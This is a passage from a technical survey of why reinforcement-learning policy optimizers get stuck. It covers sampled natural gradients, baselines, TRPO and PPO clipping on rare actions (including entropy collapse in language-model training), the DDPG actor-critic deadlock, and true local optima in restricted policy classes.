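On the chain, the policy therefore improves first at the state next to the reward, although the starting policy almost never gets there. Moving forward from that state has a large advantage, and the update uses it at full strength. Once the policy has improved there, moving forward from the previous state becomes more valuable, and so on back to the start.

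An agent that learns from episodes has no data on the last state until it reaches it. The natural gradient can cancel the effect of a visitation frequency of one in a billion, but not of zero. A neural network still produces action probabilities for unvisited states, but they are a by-product of what it learned in other states.

### A run of bad luck

Sampling can cause trouble even in a problem with one state, where every action is available from the start. Mei, Dai and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied an algorithm that tries one action per update. If it tries action $a$ and earns $r(a)$, its estimate of that action's reward is $r(a)/\pi(a)$, and its estimate for every other action is zero. These estimates are correct on average, since rarely tried actions get proportionally larger values. The natural-gradient update is then

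$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\frac{r(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

for the action tried, with no change to the others. Because all rewards are positive, every action becomes more likely each time the policy tries it.

Suppose one action earns 1.0 and the other earns 0.9, the step size is 0.4, and the policy starts out equally likely to choose either. If the policy happens to try the worse action several times in a row, the probability of the better one falls as follows.

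| Times in a row | Natural gradient | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 7% |
| 100 | about $10^{-14}$% | 1.4% |

With the natural gradient, the chance that the policy picks the worse action forever is the product of that action's probabilities at each step, $0.5 \times 0.67 \times 0.78 \times \dots$, which comes to about 16%. With the plain gradient, this product goes to zero, so the policy will eventually try the better action.

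Mei and colleagues proved that this holds in general. With the sampled natural gradient, every action, however poor, has a positive chance of ending up with all the probability. The plain softmax gradient converges to the best action in probability: the chance that its return falls short of the best by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. Rescaling the plain gradient to a fixed length, like using the natural gradient, speeds up learning when gradients are exact but fails with positive probability when they are estimated from samples.

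### The committal rate

To measure how fast an algorithm commits, Mei and colleagues imagine that it samples the same action $a$ forever. The *committal rate* is

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\big\{\alpha \ge 0 : t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] \text{ stays bounded as } t \to \infty\big\}.$$

The rate is 1 if the probability of trying anything else shrinks like $1/t$, 2 if it shrinks like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of 1 for every action, and the sampled natural gradient has an infinite rate.

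If the rate is above 1 for any suboptimal action, the method has a positive probability of never converging to the best policy. The policy has a nonzero chance of repeating one action forever if its probabilities of trying another, added up over all future steps, have a finite sum. The sum of $1/t^k$ is finite only when $k > 1$, which is why the threshold is 1. Above that threshold, a few unlucky samples can make a suboptimal action more likely. The policy then samples it more often, and later updates raise its probability again, in a loop that may never end.

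A low rate does not guarantee success. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

Fast learning therefore carries a risk. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can have at most one of these properties:

- it converges to the best policy with probability 1;
- with positive probability, it converges to some deterministic policy faster than $1/t$.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm commits to the best action at the same rate as to at least one worse action. It also assumes that sampling the best action every time gives that action at least as high a probability as any other sequence of samples would. An algorithm given a rough estimate of the best action's reward in advance could avoid meeting the first condition, but that is the kind of information it has to learn.

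The analysis also assumes that there is a single best action and that rewards are positive and free of noise. The failure is more striking without noise, because trying an action once reveals its exact reward. The paper leaves open the extension to noisy rewards.

Mei and colleagues use the theorem to explain why TRPO and PPO can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. If failures are due to chance, running several copies and keeping the best should help. In the two-action example, three independent runs would all lock in the worse action about 0.4% of the time.

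The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because TRPO and PPO use large batches, subtract a baseline and limit each update. The theorem still applies to batches of any fixed size, but a large batch can make failure very unlikely. If the best action has a probability of 1%, only about one in 23,000 batches of 1,000 independent tries will miss it. Failure is much more likely when an action earns a reward only in a state that the policy seldom reaches, as on the chain.

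### What a baseline changes

The trap in the two-action example depends on every reward making the chosen action more likely. Subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the update to $\eta\,(r(a)-b)/\pi(a)$, so an action that earns less than $b$ becomes less likely when the policy tries it. The baseline doesn't change the exact gradient, and people usually include one to reduce noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it also affects which policy the algorithm ends up with.

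The simplest test had two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline made even the worthless action appear to earn 1. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the natural gradient settled on the worthless action 5%, 14% and 22% of the time, from the smallest step size to the largest.

To separate this effect from noise, Chung and colleagues computed the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate, then raised or lowered it by the same amount, which increases the variance equally in either direction. They used a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where the policy initially had about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best action. Some of the 15 runs with the lowered baseline ended on the second-best action, while all 15 with the raised baseline found the best one. Even the minimum-variance baseline led to some failures, and Chung and colleagues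 proved that such failures can occur with it on this kind of problem. With a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, although the gradient estimates are noisier.

A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, where two nearby goals gave rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 and a distant one gave 1. The algorithm used exact action values, so errors in those values cannot explain the result. With the baseline lowered by 1, the policy quickly became nearly deterministic and reached no goal. With higher baselines, the policy stayed more random and collected more reward, but it did not fully converge to the best route.

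TRPO and PPO normally use an estimate of the state's value as the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the exact value is enough to remove the trap in problems with one state. As the policy concentrates on one action, the value approaches that action's reward, so the advantage shrinks toward zero and sampling the action again barely raises its probability. The committal rate drops from infinity to 1. The sampled natural gradient then converges to the best action with probability 1 (if rewards are noisy, the step size must be small enough), and the gap to the best return shrinks like $1/t$.

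With only two actions and noiseless rewards, this baseline works because the value always lies between the two rewards, so the worse action loses probability every time the policy selects it. Noise reduction cannot explain why the baseline works, because the noise in the updates remains unbounded with or without it.

Convergence can still take a very long time. In a test with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with an 88% chance of choosing an action worth 0.95, while the best action was worth 0.97. Its expected reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before the policy moved to the better action.

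The theorem also covers problems with many states, but only if training can start in every state. The agent then no longer has to find its way to the reward, which is the difficulty in the chain. The proof assumes the exact value is known, and the effect of estimating it remains an open question. If a value network underestimates the value, ordinary actions look better than average and the policy commits to them, as with Chung and colleagues' low baselines.

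Chung and colleagues also proved that the natural gradient converges with any bounded baseline if a separate policy picks the actions and keeps trying all of them often enough. Using a separate policy breaks the loop between sampling and updating, and the lock-in disappears, which is good evidence that the loop causes it.

### TRPO takes a full step even when it has learned nothing

TRPO adds a further risk, because it scales every step to its KL limit, however small the gradient. Combining its formulas for the direction and length of a step, with gradient $g$, Fisher matrix $F$ and KL limit $\delta$, gives a total change in the parameters of

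$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

Multiplying $g$ by any positive number leaves $\Delta\theta$ unchanged.

When a batch contains no reward, small errors in the value network are enough to make TRPO take a full-size step in a meaningless direction. Collecting more data does not shorten the step. A batch 100 times larger would shrink a purely random error in the gradient about tenfold, but TRPO would scale the step back up.

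In the older natural-gradient method that Schulman and colleagues compared with TRPO, steps shrink with the gradient, so a tiny false gradient would barely move the policy. TRPO's fixed KL step helps when the gradient is small but accurate, but TRPO takes a step of the same KL size when a small gradient is false.

With one state, two actions and $\delta = 0.01$, eleven steps in the same direction take the policy from even odds to about 99.5% for one action. If each batch pushed in a random direction, the policy would need roughly 120 updates on average to get close to certainty. Steps also have a larger proportional effect on rare actions. If one action has a probability of 99.9%, the next step in its favor cuts the other from 0.1% to about 0.001%. Errors in later batches can push the policy back, but only if those batches still produce a gradient.

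These figures are derived for an idealized case, not measured from TRPO in use, but they fit the runs in which Morere and colleagues saw TRPO wander through a flat region.

The line search does not prevent such steps, because it computes the surrogate objective from the same batch and the same false advantages. A step that follows the errors therefore passes the check. The line search shortens steps that are too long, but detecting a step in the wrong direction would require new episodes.

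### PPO's clip and unlikely actions

PPO limits the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, which gives likely actions more room to grow than unlikely ones. With the usual clip width of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase once an action's probability has risen from 60% to 72%, a gain of 12 percentage points, or from 1% to 1.2%, a gain of 0.2 points.

In *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) worked out the consequences for a problem with three actions that earn 1, 0.5 and −50. The policy starts by choosing these actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their simplified version of PPO tries one action per update and multiplies its probability by 1.2 if the reward is positive or by 0.8 if it is negative. It then adjusts the other two probabilities by equal amounts so that all three still add up to 1.

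| Action tried | Chance | Best action's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Runner-up | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The expected probability of the best action after one update is

$$0.2 \times 0.24 + 0.6 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \times 0.22 = 0.176.$$

The best action has become less likely on average, even though its reward is twice that of the second-best action. The second-best action gains more probability because the policy samples it three times as often and each sample can raise its probability by three times as much. The size of the reward makes no difference, since the clip is the same for a reward of 1 as for a reward of 0.5.

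Wang and colleagues proved that the best action's expected probability keeps falling with each update if it starts low enough. They calculated that it falls to about 0.1% after six updates. That speed is partly an artifact, because their calculation omits the correction that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Without that correction, trying the runner-up three times in a row would raise its probability above 1.

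A baseline would not help at first, because the average reward under the starting policy is −9.5 and the runner-up's reward is far above that. The runner-up would stay above average until the worst action was about a hundred times less likely than the best one. The worst action had the same effect in the exact-gradient example with three actions, but here sampling and clipping add to the problem.

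Wang and colleagues then ran PPO on this discrete problem with random starting policies, and on a continuous one where actions between 1 and 2 earned 0.5 and actions between 2.5 and 5 earned 1. PPO got trapped in 30% of the discrete trials and 20% of the continuous ones, while a plain policy gradient found the best action in both problems. They conclude that the fixed clip is the main cause. Each method had only ten trials, so a difference of two or three failures could be chance, and the calculation is stronger evidence than the experiment.

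### Why a KL limit is looser on rare actions

A KL limit applies to the whole distribution, and each action contributes in proportion to its old probability. A large relative change in a rare action is therefore cheap. For an action with old probability $p$ and new probability $pX$, Wang and colleagues find the largest ratio $X$ that a limit of $\delta$ allows by solving

$$(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-pX} - p\log X = \delta.$$

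With $\delta = 0.01$, the equation gives the following limits.

| Old probability | Highest new probability under the KL limit | PPO's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 60% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 12% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.35% | 0.12% |

Wang and colleagues built a version of PPO that widens the clipping range for rare actions. It found the best action in almost all the small trials and earned more than standard PPO on five of six simulated robot tasks. Widening the range to 0.6 for every action failed on most of the tasks, so the improvement did not come simply from allowing larger changes.

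The KL limit also allows proportionally larger decreases in an action's probability than increases. Under the same limit, one update could in principle cut the probability from 0.1% to about two in a hundred million. TRPO therefore lets a good rare action become more likely quickly once the policy has tried it, but does little to keep an untried one from becoming even rarer.

PPO's clip has a related gap, because its objective includes only the actions in the batch. Raising the probability of a sampled action lowers the probabilities of the others, and no term in the objective limits how far an unsampled action's probability can fall. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt tested this in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), using 100 actions. Half gave no reward, nearly all the rest gave about 0.5, and one gave 1. Standard PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about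 half of its runs. When a batch missed the best action, the update made the mediocre ones more likely, so the next batch was more likely to miss the best action too.

Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduced PPO's failures to 15%. A version that replaced the clip with a penalty on KL divergence succeeded in all 20 runs, probably because the penalty also covers unsampled actions. But with 1,000 actions, the penalized version found the best one in only about 30% of runs, compared with less than 10% for the clipped version. A better limit on updates slows the fall in the probability of untried actions, but the policy still has to sample the best action.

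### Gaussian policies

With continuous actions, the policy's width also affects the size of its updates. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient update from an action $a$ moves the mean in proportion to $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$ times the advantage. For an action two standard deviations above the mean, this factor is $2/\sigma$, which is 4 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and 40 when $\sigma = 0.05$. Because the second policy is also ten times narrower, the same advantage and learning rate move its mean 100 times as far relative to its width.

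Hsu and colleagues tested PPO on a problem where only actions between −1 and −0.8 earned a meaningful reward. PPO moved to this region and narrowed its policy, but after about ten updates it drifted away to where the rewards were pure noise. By then the policy was too narrow to find the region again. The clip did not prevent this, because it neither limits the step that crosses the cut-off nor pulls the policy back afterward. A KL penalty does pull the policy back, and it reduced the problem.

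Starting with a Gaussian policy can also favor the worse option. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward had a mediocre peak at 1 and a better one at −2. PPO started with a policy centered on 0 and went to the mediocre peak. Hsu and colleagues avoided this with a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded range of actions and can start out almost uniform.

Wang and colleagues also tried Beta policies on their continuous problem, but these got trapped much as Gaussian policies did. This is compatible with Hsu and colleagues' result if Beta policies help mainly because they start out uniform. Hsu and colleagues expect a Beta policy to fail when the best region is narrow and a good but suboptimal one is wide. They add that standard benchmarks tend to hide these failures. The simulated robot tasks have bounded actions and mostly smooth rewards with one peak, and the Atari games have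 at most 18 actions.

### Raising the ceiling for language models

The clip's effect on rare actions has become a practical concern in training language models, where each action is a choice among many thousands of tokens. *DAPO* (2025) describes a rapid fall in *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is, during training with PPO or GRPO. The tokens whose probability increases were limited by the upper clip had an average probability below 0.2. The proposed remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit on the ratio without changing the lower one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical limits of 0.8 and 1.28, instead of 0.8 and 1.2.

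*DLER* (2025) and *CE-GPPO* (2025) also find that clipping mostly affects low-probability tokens. *DLER* reports that many of the clipped tokens are transitional words that begin a new step of reasoning, which would explain why clipping them narrows the range of solutions a model tries. *CE-GPPO* argues that the gradients lost by clipping low-probability tokens strongly influence entropy.

In *BAPO* (2025), raising the upper limit improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower limit made both worse. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' method, which loosens both limits for rare actions. In their tests on robots and games, however, the method kept the policy more random.

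The clip is probably not the only cause of the collapse. If every update multiplied a token's probability by the clip's upper limit, a token at 1% would reach 50% after 22 updates with a limit of 1.2 and after 16 with a limit of 1.28. The six-update difference is small compared with the time a model may need to sample a rare token in a successful answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Clip-Higher on its own delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it.

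## When reward is found but a deterministic policy still does not move

An agent can find the reward many times, store every success, and still never learn to repeat it. This can happen with DDPG, which outputs a single action in each state and improves it by following the gradient of a critic's value estimate. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) demonstrated this in *The problem with DDPG*, using a task so easy that poor exploration cannot explain the failures.

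### One small step to the left

The agent has a position between 0 and 1 and starts at 0. Each action moves it by up to 0.1 in either direction. If a move would take it below 0, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it earns nothing, and the episode ends after 50 steps. Any step to the left from the start, however small, solves the task.

Matheron and colleagues ran each version of DDPG with 10,000 random seeds. With the standard correlated noise, 94% of runs succeeded. That noise starts from zero in every episode, so the agent's earliest moves stay close to its policy's choices. They therefore tried replacing the policy's action with a random one on 10% of steps. This gives the agent at least a 5% chance of success on the first step of every episode, whatever its policy. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 steps.

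In all the failed runs, the policy moved right by the full 0.1 in every state. These runs had plenty of successes to learn from. After each failed episode, DDPG trained on 5,000 stored samples, of which about six on average contained a reward.

Success depended on how early the first reward came:

| First reward | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Within the first 50 steps (63% of runs) | 100% |
| After the first 50 steps | 96% |
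| Not within the first 1,600 steps | 87% |

### How the actor and critic get stuck

DDPG's critic $Q(s,a)$ and its policy $\pi_\theta(s)$, the actor, are separate networks. If a stored action earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the critic's target for that action is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi_\theta(s')\big),$$

or just $r$ if the episode ended there. The actor's parameters change in proportion to

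$$\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta} \times \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}.$$

The deadlock develops in four steps.

1. **The actor drifts to an extreme action.** Matheron and colleagues removed the reward and trained both networks on randomly chosen states and actions. In all ten runs, the actor soon moved by the full 0.1 in every state, always left or always right. Exploration noise cannot have caused this, because the agent played no episodes. A new critic's estimates are close to zero but not perfectly flat, and the actor follows whatever slope they have.

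2. **The critic learns the value of that policy.** Suppose the actor always moves right. An action then has value 1 if it crosses 0 immediately, and 0 otherwise. From position 0.15, a full step left leads to 0.05, where another full step left would earn the reward. But the critic's target assumes that the actor chooses the next move. The actor would go right, so the critic gives the first step left no value.

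3. **The slope at the actor's action is zero.** At the start, every move left has value 1 and every other action has value 0. The actor's choice is 0.1, and choosing 0.09 instead would also be worth 0.

4. **Both networks stop changing.** The critic's estimate already matches its target for every possible sample, including the rewarded ones. The actor has no slope to follow.

Matheron and colleagues proved that this flatness occurs in any deterministic environment where reaching a reward $r$ ends the episode. An action's value is then $\gamma^N r$, where $N$ is the number of further steps the policy needs. A slightly different action usually leaves $N$ the same. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1, needing 11 more steps instead of 10 lowers the value from 0.904 to 0.895 in a single jump, with no slope on either side. Wherever the exact value function has a gradient with respect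 to the action, that gradient is zero. This is true for good policies as well as bad ones, so on such tasks DDPG can improve only while its critic is somewhat inaccurate.

The critic's errors usually help the actor. The actor drifted right in about half of the runs, but only about 1% of runs failed. A neural network cannot reproduce a vertical jump, so it usually creates a slope that the actor can climb. In a failed run that Matheron and colleagues examined, the network had instead created a dip between the actor's choice and the rewarded actions, which left the actor on a false peak. The proof applies to perfectly flat values, so it explains how a deadlock can exist but not how often one occurs.

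The deadlock also requires the critic to converge to the value of the current policy before the actor has changed much. If the actor changed fast enough to keep outputting the action with the highest critic value, DDPG would behave like Q-learning, which can learn from actions its own policy would not have chosen.

### Why better data does not help

Matheron and colleagues tested whether good experience could get stuck DDPG runs learning again. After 20,000 training steps, they let the optimal policy choose all the actions, which gave DDPG ideal data. The stuck runs did not recover, though they should have if poor exploration had been the cause.

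DDPG fails to learn from this data because both of its updates depend on what the actor would do now. The critic estimates the next state's value using the action the actor would now take there, even if a different action led to the reward. The actor's update uses only the state from each stored step, not the action or the reward. This may partly explain why DDPG improved so little on Continuous Mountain Car when Colas and colleagues gave it successful episodes.

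TRPO does not need the slope of $Q$, because it compares the results of different actions that its policy sampled. Suppose a Gaussian policy at the start position has a mean of $\mu = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$. About 2.3% of its actions go left and earn the reward. If only the first step counts, the expected reward is the probability of going left, and its derivative with respect to the mean is

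$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) \approx -1.1,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Averaging over random actions has turned the jump into a slope. A batch with 1,000 first steps would contain about 23 successes, and TRPO would make those actions more likely.

This works only while the policy is random enough. With a standard deviation of 0.02, about three actions in ten million would go left, and almost no batch would contain a success. TRPO can therefore get stuck on this task too, but only because it no longer samples the reward. TRPO also could not have used the optimal policy's episodes.

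### Remedies for the deadlock

The deadlock requires a flat critic, a critic target that depends on the actor, and an actor that follows only the local slope. Changing any of the three could break it.

A denser reward can give the critic a slope, but Matheron and colleagues warn that it can also mislead the agent or change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, but it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so it cannot give an accurate critic a slope.

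The critic's target could use the best action in the next state instead of the actor's choice, but that action is hard to find when actions are continuous. Another option is a critic that estimates state values and raises its estimate whenever an action turns out better than expected. Matheron and colleagues caution that such a critic may be less stable when it is a neural network.

DDPG-argmax changes how the actor is trained. It samples 100 random actions and trains the actor to move toward the one the critic rates highest. On the one-dimensional task, its success rate quickly reached 100%. Random sampling becomes much less effective as actions gain dimensions. If good actions fill a tenth of the range in each of six dimensions, only one random action in a million is good. The actor could instead move toward any stored action that did better than the critic's estimate for the actor's own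 choice, which would use the successes that DDPG ignores.

DDPG-argmax also outperformed DDPG on a version of Half-Cheetah that gives a reward only when the runner exceeds a set speed. Matheron and colleagues then had a good pretrained policy play one episode in every 20. DDPG did much better but still did not fully solve the task, while DDPG-argmax's results did not change. The researchers conclude that the actor's update is DDPG's main weakness. But the extra data helped DDPG, so a lack of good experience must have been part of its problem. Their proof also doesn't cover this task, because rewards in this task do not end the episode.

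### TD3 and SAC

TD3, a successor to DDPG, uses two critics to avoid overestimating values and updates its actor less often than its critics. Matheron and colleagues expect it to share the deadlock because it uses the same kind of actor and critic updates as DDPG, but they did not test it on the one-dimensional task. Updating the actor less often could even make the deadlock more likely, since it gives the critics more time to settle.

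SAC, which rewards its policy for staying random, solved the one-dimensional task almost immediately. In *AFU*, Perrin-Gilbert (2024) explains that where the critic is flat, SAC tries a wider range of actions until it reaches a slope.

Perrin-Gilbert, who co-wrote the original DDPG study, found a different task on which SAC does get stuck. The task has one state and actions from −1 to 1. Actions below −0.6 earn 0, and all others earn $5 - 100(a-0.1)^2$. The best action is 0.1, which earns 5, but the reward falls to −76 at 1 and to −44 at −0.6. While SAC's policy is wide, it does better by moving left, away from the worst penalties. Once the policy has narrowed, it is trapped to the left of −0.6, because every path to the best action crosses the penalties. SAC's critic was very accurate by then, so the failure came from how the actor used it.

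Perrin-Gilbert's remedy, AFU-beta, trains a separate estimate of the best action and removes the part of the actor's gradient that points away from that estimate. AFU-beta solved the task. On seven standard simulated control tasks, it did about as well as a version without this correction, possibly because such traps are rare in those tasks.

### Later tests on harder tasks

In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) studied robot tasks where only certain separate regions of the action range work. TD3's actor often settled on a poor peak in the critic's estimates. Their method, SAVO, adds actors to search for better peaks, then takes the action with the highest critic estimate. Performance fell sharply when they removed the extra actors from a trained agent but kept its critic, so the remaining actor could not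 find good actions even with a good critic. In a separate grid-world task, periodically resetting TD3's networks did not help.

SAVO gives each extra actor a copy of the critic in which every value below the best one found so far is raised to that level. This removes low peaks but creates flat regions like those that stop DDPG. Jain and colleagues therefore train a smoother approximation that still slopes in those regions. On the unrestricted versions of the robot tasks, SAVO and most of the other methods did equally well, so the problem depends heavily on the task.

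Mazes are harder for DDPG for several reasons. In *PBCS* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2020), DDPG and TD3 failed in all but the simplest two-dimensional mazes. DDPG was still unreliable in mazes larger than 2 by 2 cells when the researchers gave it a successful path, starting points that moved gradually back from the goal, and a denser reward. Splitting the path into short sections, each with its own policy, solved mazes of at least 7 by 7 cells. Matheron and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to known instabilities in DDPG, such as a critic that spreads value through walls. The deadlock may also have contributed, but this experiment did not isolate its effect.

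*ETGL-DDPG* (Futuhi, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) cites the original DDPG study as a reason to find rewards early. It adds to DDPG a search for rarely visited states, a separate store of successful episodes, and critic targets that use the rewards from the rest of an episode. In a successful episode, the target is the return the agent received, so it no longer depends on the actor's current choice.

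With all three changes, the method did better than DDPG, TD3 and SAC on six sparse-reward tasks, with five runs per task. The search helped most, and in the hardest maze it was the only change that gave DDPG any success by itself. The new critic target alone improved results on two tasks and worsened them on two others. Futuhi and colleagues did not check whether DDPG's actors had stopped moving, so these results are better evidence about exploration than about the deadlock.

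The deadlock may also affect practical applications. Trukhan, Mazhnik and Oganov (2025), in *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used TD3 to move the atoms of a crystal into a stable arrangement. One of their rewards was −1 for every step until the forces on the atoms were small enough. If a policy never finishes, every action has the same value (−100 with a discount factor of 0.99), so the critic is flat even though the agent receives a reward at every step.

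This reward should have taught TD3 to finish in fewer steps, but it did no better than rewards based on the forces. It did especially badly when Trukhan and colleagues added noise to the actions, which made successful endings rarer. The average remaining force was 63.5 meV/Å, compared with 1.6 meV/Å when they added noise to the states instead. They suggest that the deadlock partly explains this, but did not verify it. Training first on a smoother reward and then switching to the step penalty matched a classical optimizer on a single crystal structure, but did not reliably improve results on a varied set.

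Two studies describe similar symptoms. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a failed spacecraft controller that kept two of its three torques near their limits. Its critic rated a wide range of actions equally, which made it easy for the actor to stop there. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), DDPG and TD3 settled on one constant action in a game where players respond to each other's reputations. TD3's extra safeguards did not help. The paper attributes this failure to a different cause, the critic's inability to capture how an action affects the other player's later behavior.

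## True local optima and the shape of the return surface

A true local optimum is a peak in the return itself. Whether a bad one exists depends on which policies the parameters can represent and which states the training episodes reach. DDPG can also stop on a peak that exists only in its critic's estimates, which is not a true local optimum.

### When bad local optima cannot exist

Suppose a policy has a separate probability for every action in every state, and training episodes can start anywhere. If the policy is not the best one, at least one state has an action with a positive advantage. Training visits that state, so making the action slightly more likely raises the return. Some small change therefore improves every policy that is not optimal, and there are no bad local optima. (The climb can still take extremely long from a saturated softmax policy.)

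The argument fails if, during training, the agent never visits the state where its policy needs to change. DeWeese and Qu give an example in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, where an agent starts in the middle of a row of seven cells. The reward per step is 1 in cell 1, −3 in cells 5 and 6, and 20 in cell 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, always moving left gives a return of 7.29 and always moving right gives 140.67.

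If an agent that always moves left takes one step right and then goes back to moving left, it earns only 3.2. Making that step slightly more likely therefore lowers the return, and small changes to the policy in cells 5 to 7 cannot make up for the loss. Always moving left is a true local optimum, even though the policy has separate probabilities for every cell.

A level path on the return surface leads from this optimum to a climb, but the gradient is zero along the level part. The agent never enters cells 5 and 6, so its policy there could change completely without affecting the return. Once that policy moved right in both cells, moving right from the start would increase the return. If some episodes started in cell 6, the agent would soon learn to move right there, and the trap would disappear.

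### A trap in a class that contains the best policy

Limiting what the policy can represent can create local optima even when training covers every state. In *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, Bhandari and Russo use a problem with two states, left and right. The reward is −1 for each step spent staying in the left state, 0 for staying in the right state, and −2 for moving between them. The policy's only parameter, $\theta$, is the probability of choosing "right" in either state. Setting $\theta = 1$ gives the best possible policy.

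With a discount factor of 0.8 and 60% of episodes starting on the left, the expected total cost works out as

$$C(\theta) = 5.4 + 7.8\,\theta - 12\,\theta^2.$$

The cost is 5.4 at $\theta = 0$ and 1.2 at $\theta = 1$, but it peaks at about 6.7 at $\theta = 0.325$. Gradient descent from any point below 0.325 ends at $\theta = 0$. The policy must choose "right" more than 65% of the time before it does better than never choosing it.

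The cause is easiest to see at $\theta = 0$. From the left state, staying gives a total return of $-5$. Moving right once gives a reward of $-2$, and the policy then moves straight back for another $-2$, so the return, counting later steps, is $-6.8$. In the right state, choosing "right" raises the return from $-6$ to $-4.8$. But the agent spends most of its time in the left state, and because the two states share $\theta$, raising it for one also raises it for the other.

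If the policy has a separate probability for each state, it no longer gets stuck. It first learns to stay in the right-hand state. Once it stays there more than 75% of the time, moving right from the left-hand state also becomes worthwhile.

Bhandari and Russo turn this difference into a general condition, *closure under policy improvement*. A class is closed if, for every policy in it, the class also contains a policy that takes the best action in each state, assuming that the old policy takes over afterwards. The one-parameter class fails this condition at $\theta = 0$, where the best actions are "left" in the left state and "right" in the right state.

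Bhandari and Russo's "Global Optimality Guarantees for Policy Gradient Methods" proves that every stationary point is optimal if the policy class is closed under policy improvement, training covers the states that an optimal policy visits, and the one-step problem of choosing better actions has no suboptimal stationary points of its own. The class can be much smaller than the set of all policies. For example, linear policies are enough for steering a linear system with quadratic costs. If the task has a fixed number of steps and the policy has separate parameters for each step, the class only needs to contain an optimal policy, but training must also be able to start at later steps.

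### Where neural networks fall

A neural network shares its weights across states, so a change that helps in one state can do harm in another, as in the two-state problem. The sharing is looser than in that problem because a large network can learn to treat different states differently. Bhandari and Russo also bound how bad a stationary point can be when the policy class is only approximately closed, and this bound could apply to a flexible enough network. The condition is hard to check because it concerns every policy the network can represent. Even a very large network cannot distinguish two states that look identical to its sensors.

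For general policy classes, theory guarantees much less. Ordinary policy gradients may end at a saddle point. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2019) proves that a modified method, which periodically takes larger steps, escapes saddle points with high probability. The proof assumes that rewards are all positive or all negative, and that moving in any direction in parameter space changes the policy's action probabilities. The second assumption excludes many neural networks, because they can represent the same policy with many different weights.

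Adding a constant to every reward in an endless task can meet the condition on rewards by making them all positive. But this raises every policy's return equally, so it doesn't move any saddle or change the exact gradient. Any benefit must therefore come from its effect on the noise in the gradient estimates. In a pendulum task, Zhang and colleagues found that slightly reshaping the reward to meet the condition led to better final policies.

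### Trying a policy for several steps

According to DeWeese and Qu, the two-state trap arises because the gradient doesn't account for repeated deviations. If a policy that always goes left starts going right with a tiny probability $\epsilon$, it goes right twice with a probability of about $\epsilon^2$. The derivative of that term is zero at $\epsilon = 0$, so the gradient reflects only what happens when the agent goes right once and omits the benefit of staying on the right.

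The *k-step policy gradient* treats a random policy as a probability distribution over deterministic ones. It draws one, follows it for $k$ steps and then draws again. In the two-state problem, drawing "always right" from the left state has a cost of $2 + 6 \times 0.8^k$ if the agent then goes back to always moving left. This is 6.8 for one step, 5.84 for two and 5.07 for three, compared with 5 for staying. At three steps, the reduction in cost in the right state outweighs the small remaining increase in the left state, so $\theta = 0$ is no longer a local optimum.

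The guarantee applies to every stationary point when the parameters are the lottery's probabilities. The average cost of the policies in the lottery exceeds the cost of the best deterministic policy in the class by at most

$$\frac{8\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. In the two-state problem this rules out the bad policy only from $k = 14$ onward, so the bound is cautious. It does not depend on how well training covers the states.

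DeWeese and Qu also tested problems where two agents must cooperate without seeing each other's full situation. In one, each agent holds the number 0 or 1 and sees only its own. Matching on 1 earns a higher reward than matching on 0, but switching is penalized. The ordinary policy gradient gets stuck at always choosing 0, which earns 24.2, while always choosing 1 earns 95.8. Three steps are enough to escape, but a harder task, where the agents must stand on two buttons at the same time, takes seven.

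Looking slightly further ahead can make a good plan seem worse. In the row of seven cells, two trial steps to the right leave the agent among the cells with negative rewards, for a total of about −2.5. A third step takes it to cell 7 and raises the total to 9.6, more than the 7.29 for going left.

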